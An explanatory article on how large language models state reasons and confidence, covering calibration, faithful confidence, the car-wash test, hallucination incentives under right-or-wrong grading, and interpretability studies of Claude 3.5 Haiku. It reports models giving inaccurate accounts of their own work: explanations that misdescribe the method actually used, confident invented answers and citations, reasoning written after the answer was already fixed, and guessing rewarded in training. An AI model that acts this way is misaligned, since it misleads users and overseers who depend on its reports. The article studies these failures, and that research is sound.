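# Fluent reasoning and self-knowledge of uncertainty in large language models

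## What a model says about its reasoning and what it knows about its own uncertainty

A large language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. When asked a question, it can give reasons for its answer and, on request, estimate how sure it is. Research on these self-reports compares them with whether the answer is right and with the information about the answer in the model's internal processing. These three do not always match, because a model can write an orderly justification whether or not the answer has a good basis.

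For example, suppose someone wants to get their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces replies from Google's Gemini and from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, that both recommend walking. One states that "it is definitely faster and more convenient to walk" and gives numbered reasons why driving so short a distance is inefficient. The other also numbers its reasons, and makes an exception for people who have trouble walking. These reasons are fine for a short trip in general, but both replies overlook that the car has to be at the car wash.

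In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, an early-2026 trial by the vendor Opper, 42 of the 53 models wrongly answered "walk" on a single run. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among those that answered correctly, so the error is not a fixed limit of the technology. The models that failed may still have had the fact they needed. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a 100-metre version of the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times and got no correct answers. Jo then added an instruction to work through situation, task, action and result in turn, which made the model write down the goal before reaching a conclusion, and 85% of its answers were correct.

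Wu and colleagues built 1,145 questions of the same type, each with an impossible premise obscured by many numbers. They kept questions that models tend to get wrong, so the failure rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Some replies mentioned the obstacle and then carried out the request anyway. When the researchers later asked four of the models about the fact alone, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of those cases. So the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it properly in their confident plans. These experiments don't settle whether anything inside a model registers doubt while it writes such a plan.

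### Predicting text and assessing an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, $x_1,\dots,x_t$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers, called activations, can carry information that never appears in the text.

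This loop produces everything the model writes, including its reasons. *Stated reasoning* is text in which a model gives steps or reasons for an answer, before or after the answer itself. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write a long working text, called the *reasoning trace*, before its final answer.

It matters whether a model gives its answer before or after its reasons. If the answer comes first, the model produces reasons that are likely to follow it, and it can do this for a wrong answer too. If the reasons come first, the answer is a continuation of them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a toy experiment on this with models that take images as well as text. The model reasons and answers, then does so again with its earlier rounds still in the input. After one round, the model's own earlier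 text is enough to raise the probability of the answer tokens to almost 1 (a log-probability of almost zero), but accuracy doesn't improve.

Picking an answer is also a different task from judging how likely it is to be right. Asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, a model might put half its probability on "George Eliot" and half on "Mary Ann Evans". The next token is then uncertain, even though both names refer to the same person and either would be correct. On another question, the model might put 95% of its probability on a popular misconception.

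Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe two ways to measure a model's confidence in its answer. Researchers can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, and the number or label it gives is its *stated confidence*. Or they can read token probabilities, such as the probability of "true" when a second prompt asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. According to Steyvers and Peters, measures from token probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The two measures can differ because a stated confidence of 70% is itself a few predicted tokens, and nothing in how the model generates text guarantees that it draws on the token probabilities researchers read.

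A few more terms will recur:

- *Decisiveness* is how certain a passage sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies to any text, including text in which nobody asked for a confidence.
- *Internal confidence* is an estimate of the model's certainty from token probabilities, repeated samples or activations instead of from its words about itself.
- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations.
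- The *epistemic state* is what the internal processing carries about an answer and how likely it is to be right. Nobody observes this directly. Every measure of internal confidence is a proxy for it, and the proxies can disagree.

### Three relations that people confuse

"Does the model know how sure it should be?" can mean any of three things.

1. Do the words match the facts? This is *calibration*. Of the answers to which a model attaches 70% confidence, 70% should be right, or in general $P(\text{right}\mid\text{stated confidence}=c)=c$.
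2. Do the words match the internal state? This is *faithful confidence*, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step $s$ of a trace as $F(s)=1-|D(s)-C(s)|$, where $D$ is decisiveness and $C$ is internal confidence. A step that sounds 0.9 certain over an internal confidence of 0.5 scores 0.6.
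3. Does the internal state match the facts? If internal confidence is just as high on wrong answers as on right ones, the model holds no usable information about its own errors in that signal, and more candid wording would not help anyone.

Confidence can have the right average level and still be useless for deciding which answers to check, which complicates the first and third relations. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

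A hypothetical model can show how one of the relations can hold while another fails. The model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gets 45 of the 50 questions that are easy for it and 15 of the 50 that are hard. In the table, calibration is the measure for the comparisons with truth.

| Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Words against truth | Words against internal state | Internal state against truth |
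|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 90% on easy, 30% on hard | fails | fails | passes |
| 90% on everything | 90% on everything | fails | passes | fails |
| 60% on everything | 90% on easy, 30% on hard | passes | fails | passes |
| 60% on everything | 90% on everything | passes | fails | fails |

These are the only mixed results possible if "passes" in the fourth column means that the two sets of numbers agree on every question, because identical sets are either both calibrated or both uncalibrated.

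The remedy depends on whether the model's internal numbers distinguish easy questions from hard ones. If they do and its stated confidence doesn't, researchers can read out the numbers or train the model to express them. If both stay at 90% for every question, making the stated confidence more faithful to the numbers achieves nothing. Tests of stated confidence against correct answers need more than one metric, because a model that gives 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. The internal numbers that separate easy questions from hard ones have an AUROC of 0.81 (counting ties as half).

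Gani and colleagues found what looks like overconfidence in both a model's words and its internal confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 6% right. The average decisiveness of its traces was 0.68, and three estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73, so the two were similar on average and both were far above the accuracy. However, these scores are for steps, and a trace can contain many sound steps and still reach a wrong answer. Gani and colleagues also found a good deal of disagreement between the words and the internal estimates on individual steps, which the similar averages hide.

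### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A fourth, separate question is whether the reasons in the text brought about the answer. A model could pass every column of the table and still give reasons that played no part in its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model may get something wrong and still explain accurately how it got there, or it may give a convincing explanation that leaves out whatever actually produced the answer.

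In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that language models lack a proper "basing relation", the philosophical term for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. His evidence comes from two engineering tasks. In the first, models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, where the real causes of a speed-up are mostly hidden. The choices tended to work while the explanations gave the wrong mechanism, a gap of 31 percentage points. In the second, models tuned the training settings of another machine-learning system, with the relevant signals visible. The explanations tended to be right while the actions failed, a gap of 30 points in the other direction. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the study covers only two domains and the 61-point swing between them has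 a confidence interval of 33 to 91 points. But the explanations were coherent in both tasks, so their coherence did not show which failure had occurred.

Researchers can test fairly directly whether a reasoning model's written reasoning decides its answer by cutting the reasoning off early and making the model reply at once. If this *forced answer* already matches the final one, the rest of the trace probably didn't decide it. Probes offer another way to check. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports on 522 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In 215 of them, a probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the trace, although the model went on writing out its reasoning.

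### The human precedent

Psychologists studied the fourth question in people long before it was asked about language models. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their judgements. In one study, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer brought it up.

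In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people arrive at such reasons by consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. When the theory happens to be right, so is the report. In an experiment that supports this account, students read an extract from a novel, some with a particular passage and some without it. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet those who had read it reported that it did, and those who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect.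 The readers' reports showed no sign of *privileged access*, which is information about itself that a person or model can use and that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people are never accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. Accuracy varied a lot, but many participants were highly accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can introspect on the process of deciding. A cautious conclusion is that people sometimes invent reasons fluently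 and can't tell when they are doing it.

The standard framework for self-assessment comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), who divide metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into two levels. The object level remembers or solves problems. The meta-level receives information about how that is going (*monitoring*) and sends back adjustments (*control*). A student who senses that she hasn't absorbed a chapter is monitoring, and if she rereads it for that reason, she is exercising control. A system could have monitoring without control if it had a signal that tracked its errors but never changed what it did.

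This carries over partly to language models, which, like the shoppers, can give a plausible reason that omits the real influence. Steyvers and Peters add that people and models both tend to be overconfident, and that on the same task their confidence ratings can predict about equally well which answers are right. The proposed mechanisms are also similar. In one theory, human confidence depends on how consistently a person's candidate answers agree, which is close to estimating a model's confidence from repeated samples.

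The comparison between people and models is weaker in two respects. First, human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the processing that led to the answer. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not form one unless prompted to. Second, fluency plays a different role. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes how people get an illusion of correctness when their responses come easily. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports a similar effect in models, but the answer became more probable because the model's own text was in its input, which need not involve any feeling of ease.

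Researchers also disagree about whether models have metacognition at all. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey findings on both sides and note that many papers use the word for little more than prompting a model to review and revise its output. But models are much easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can rerun the same question a hundred times, delete one sentence from the reasoning, or read the activations while the model writes.

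### What readers take from an explanation

A reader normally sees only a model's words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches people. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia for GPT-4o. The models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' default explanations had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60.

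In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write explanations at three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") and three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statement, about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

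Wording did help when it matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed existing trials in which the two happened to match, and found that participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. Participants' own answers to the questions became no more accurate. The models are also several generations old, though the length effect depends mostly on readers.

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. In the first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in which one panel was missing from a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation (written or a heatmap), and could revise their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence on a five-point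 scale went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

The second study gave puzzles of the same kind to 100 students in five groups, with AI answers that were wrong four times out of ten. The measure of most interest was error recovery, which means rejecting a wrong AI answer and picking the right one. Participants who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the errors, against 37.5% for those who saw the model's probabilities for each option. The first version of the paper presented this as strong evidence that fluent explanations mask mistakes. In a revised version of November 2026, Cohen and colleagues found that the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055), and they dropped the "persuasion" framing and the original title. With twenty people per group and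 four wrong answers each, the two rates represent roughly 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The effect may well be real, but confirming it would take a bigger sample.

Their third study had the opposite result. Eighty students answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who read model-written explanations scored 72.5%, against 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 55.5% with explanations by human experts. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, the highest rate in the study. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because the reader can check it line by line. Showing probabilities did little good (47.0%), and one likely reason is that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. An interface can't fix that, because the failure is in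 the third relation, between the model's internal state and the truth.

Other user studies have similarly mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve accuracy. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading an AI's analysis raised participants' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but every model tested also led a small share of people into errors. The effect probably depends largely on how often the AI is right and whether the reader can check independently.

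In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for answers to scientific reasoning questions and were very persuasive even when the answers were false. Participants who had outside feedback on the model's earlier answers took its record into account, though far from perfectly. Even those who recognised that a model was unreliable were unsure whether it was making mistakes or following an instruction to mislead them.

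## Why training produces fluent reasons without matching self-knowledge

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer and partly by rewarding answers that pass a program's checks. Both stages tend to improve the model's explanations, but in their usual form neither rewards the model for reporting how likely it is to be wrong.

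### Learning to write like someone who knows

Most written explanations come from people who had already worked out the answer. A textbook solution leaves out the author's wrong turns, so a model that predicts textbook solutions well will reproduce their assured tone along with the steps. Some training text does express doubt, but "I'm not sure" in a forum post reflects a gap in the writer's knowledge, which has little to do with what the model can recall. People who write "I was born on" know the date and nearly always give it next, so a model that predicts text well will supply a date even when it has no information about the person.

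Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical version of this point. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their proof links writing statements to the task of judging whether a statement is valid. Take a test set in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random picks from a set $E$ of plausible errors. The model's own probabilities can sort them: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in what the model writes satisfies

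$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid statements. For birthdays the second term is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training text give to statements above the threshold. It should also be small, because pretraining works by lowering prediction error, and if $\delta$ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down by a constant would lower that error. So a base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

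The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so bad data isn't the cause, though it would make things worse. Under a further theorem, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how many the model never saw. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had proved an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

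In that title, "calibrated" means that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in text, not that any confidence the model states is accurate. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly, so it isn't calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for base models.

Models are notorious for inventing references to books and papers. This is awkward for the theory, because publications usually get many mentions, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of the argument, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but it means that counting one-off facts doesn't predict invented references.

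### Rewards for sounding sure

Post-training often includes *preference training*. People, or a model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and developers train the language model to produce the kind of answer that is preferred. A rater who can't check a fact can still tell whether an answer sounds confident. If raters favour the more confident answer even slightly, training rewards a confident tone. Participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues similarly favoured long explanations.

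The problem remains when a model does the rating. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), model graders rate longer answers more highly even when these contain errors, and they often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference training can amplify overconfident language.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces invented answers, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also reprint a result for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which reinforcement learning made the model's probabilities less accurate. On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the base model gave to an option was close to how often that option was right, and after reinforcement learning the match was worse. These are token probabilities, so post-training can disturb a model's internal confidence as well as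 its wording.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$ on average. "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

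*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows nothing earns an average of 0.25 per question by guessing at random, while scoring on an open question requires at least some relevant knowledge.

Under this rule, the best policy is the same at $p=0.05$ as at $p=0.95$, so the model needs to rank its candidate answers but not estimate how likely the top one is to be correct. The reward also applies to everything the model wrote on the way to its answer. When a shaky argument happens to end in the right answer, training makes the whole argument more likely, including its tone.

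Adding a penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and then taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing now earns

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p>t$. Take $t=0.75$, so that an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would earn $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ on average by answering, so it should abstain.

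| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |

The table gives the average score for answering, and abstaining always scores 0. Answering is the right decision in every row of the first column. In the other columns, the right decision depends on the row, so a model can score well only if something in its processing distinguishes the rows.

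Most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine of them gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real user requests, and its rubric may well score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini does better, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each right answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about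 −56. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy doesn't reflect less knowledge, because when the instructions said to guess every time, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### What the argument assumes, and where it is open to attack

The scoring argument applies only when the grader scores every response 1 or 0, gives 0 to every abstention, and accepts at least one substantive answer to each question. It therefore doesn't cover questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. It also treats the model as a test-taker that knows how the grading works and has beliefs about which answers are likely to be right.

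*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), written as a rebuttal, disputes that last assumption. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token, and that incentives can change the style of what it generates but not the fact that it generates. This seems weak as a claim about behaviour, since "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini gave no answer to most of the SimpleQA questions. The case for guessing doesn't really depend on beliefs either. Reinforcement learning makes whatever text scores better on average more likely, and guesses score better under right-or-wrong grading whether or not the model contains any estimate of $p$. The objection does matter when wrong answers are penalised. A model with no internal signal related to its own errors could learn to abstain more often, but it couldn't learn to abstain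 on the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

Benchmarks directly train models to guess when developers use their questions and grading as the reward in reinforcement learning. Comparing finished models by accuracy puts only indirect pressure on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that this indirect pressure is enough, because developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their scores. However, Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the guessing it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticizes their theory for naming two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) provides some evidence that the reward matters, since rewarding models for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning reduced their wrong answers.

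Grading doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because explaining better grading to finished models didn't fix it. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how many points an abstention was worth on SimpleQA, which is equivalent to stating a penalty for errors. The models abstained more as the stakes rose. But at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Either their internal estimates of $p$ were too high or they had usable estimates and didn't apply them.

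Another part of the same experiment suggests that the models had at least some usable information about whether their answers were right. The researchers had each model answer a question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and counted a disagreement as an abstention. Under ordinary grading, Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method. Whether two answers agree is some evidence of whether they are right, but a reader who sees only one confident reply doesn't get that evidence.

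Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess". Their theory is also about whether a model answers, and it explains much less about why the reasons given with a guess are so persuasive.

### Adding one way and explaining another

Looking inside a model helps show how it can give a good explanation that doesn't describe what it did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". They then traced which features influenced which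 others on a given prompt, and tested the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. They also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same two paths.

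Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying, but it learned to add as pretraining adjusted its internal arithmetic until the sums came out right, and no text describes the resulting method. A language model's design does not rule out a more accurate report, since later tokens can draw on the activations behind earlier ones. But pretraining does not reward using them this way when the schoolbook explanation is the more likely text.

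The example covers only one sum on one model, and the answer was right, so there was no error to report. "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because people often answer it with a method that justifies the result. Still, the example shows that the text of an explanation can come from a different source than the answer it explains. If that can happen when a model describes its method, it could also happen when it states its confidence, and "I'm certain" might come from the way people write about such questions.

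### How a model comes to invent an answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism that controls whether Haiku answers. They used an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, Haiku wrote "Pickleball", much as a base model would. When it was asked the same thing as an assistant, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him. So post-training had added something that suppresses the guess.

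The model seems to refuse by default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a known entity and a known answer suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport. But turning on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude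 that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present cases where it worked.

When the suppression happens by mistake, the model can invent an answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers turned them down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

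The mechanism probably responds to whether the name is familiar, and only indirectly to whether the model has learned the particular fact. The two usually go together, so the mechanism usually works, but it fails for people who appear often in the training data when the model hasn't retained the detail in question. Once the refusal is suppressed, the model completes the sentence with the most plausible candidate, and Karpathy could very plausibly have written a famous deep-learning paper.

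### Is the self-knowledge missing or badly read out?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) compare human judgement and language models at seven stages, from perception to values, and find a basic difference, or "fault line", at each. At the metacognition stage, they argue that people monitor their uncertainty and can suspend judgement, but "LLMs lack metacognition entirely", so when a model writes "I'm not sure", the words don't reflect any internal confidence signal. On this view, models invent answers because they work by predicting the next token, and a larger model will be more fluent but no better at telling true continuations from false ones.

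Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, take nearly the opposite view, calling the problem a failure of control, not of knowledge. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model would have monitoring but too little control. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer and reading tasks in which the text lacked the necessary information. Before each model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the most likely token that begins an answer with its score for the most likely token that begins an admission of ignorance. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

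Nguyen and colleagues traced the difference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers build up a tendency to answer, and later ones counteract it, often too weakly. A small classifier using the activity of these components was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference. It also worked on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on.

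Amplifying the components that promote abstention, even by a factor of 1,000, barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those components are merely too weak. The information may instead be spread over the components in a way that a trained classifier can use but simple amplification can't. This account also differs from the one for Haiku, where refusal is the default and recognition removes it. Post-training differs between developers, so each account could be right for the models it describes.

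Both studies count against the claim that models have no internal signal of uncertainty. Changing a few features in Haiku switched an admission of ignorance on or off, which shouldn't happen if such admissions are only stock phrases. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that their diagnosis would hold even for a model whose outputs were accurate and calibrated, because it would still lack the processes by which people form and test beliefs. No measurement of a model's uncertainty could refute that version, which is about what counts as judgement and doesn't affect whether a confidence signal is useful.

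Experiments can test whether the signals are about the model's own knowledge or only about the question. A question about an unknowable future, or about a passage with the key sentence missing, may look unanswerable to any reader. A model that detects this has information about the question, but not necessarily about itself. The same problem applies when a model recognises a name. A better test would use similar-looking, answerable questions, some of which the model gets right and some wrong. If the model's activations predict which answers are right better than an outside system that sees only the questions does, the model has information about its own knowledge. If the outside system does equally well, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would be closer to the truth, even though a signal exists.

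*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* partly does this. It compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, so the model's ability to retrieve the answer stays nearly the same while the honest reply changes. It also checks whether the model's internal state changes as a reward-driven account requires, and whether a surface cue could explain the result instead.

A signal about the model's own knowledge would still have to influence what the model writes. Researchers can test this by altering the signal without changing the question, then checking whether the model's hedging and abstaining change on questions it would have got wrong. They can also train a model to abstain on one subject and test it on another. If the model already had the information but expressed it poorly, a little training should carry over to the new subject. If it only learned which topics call for "I don't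 know", it should go back to guessing on the new subject.

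## Testing stated confidence against correct answers

The simplest way to test a model's self-knowledge is to ask it questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each answer, and check how often it is right at each level of confidence. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations, and it works on commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities. Many of the published claims that models are overconfident are based on it.

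Early results were encouraging. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) as finding that the leading models of the time were reasonably well calibrated when answering questions. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2026) cites the study for internal measures, such as token probabilities, in base models. It is weaker evidence of whether an assistant that writes "90% sure" is right nine times out of ten.

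### How to ask for a confidence

A tester can ask a model to state its confidence as a number or to choose a label such as "likely". Labels read more naturally, but the tester has to assign numbers to them before scoring. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, combined labels and numbers in ten options, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Their main finding also held when they used labels alone or numbers alone.

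When models state their confidence on the usual scale of 0 to 100, they mostly use only a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) put about 3,100 questions to six models and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. When Dai and Wang raised the lowest permitted number to 60, the models' replies still clustered near the top of the range. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend partly on which numbers are common in text.

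A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model, and a scale from 0 to 5 worked worst. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 1 meaning that confidence captures all the available information. Changing from 0–100 to 0–20 raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79. These gains are modest, but they require only a change of scale.

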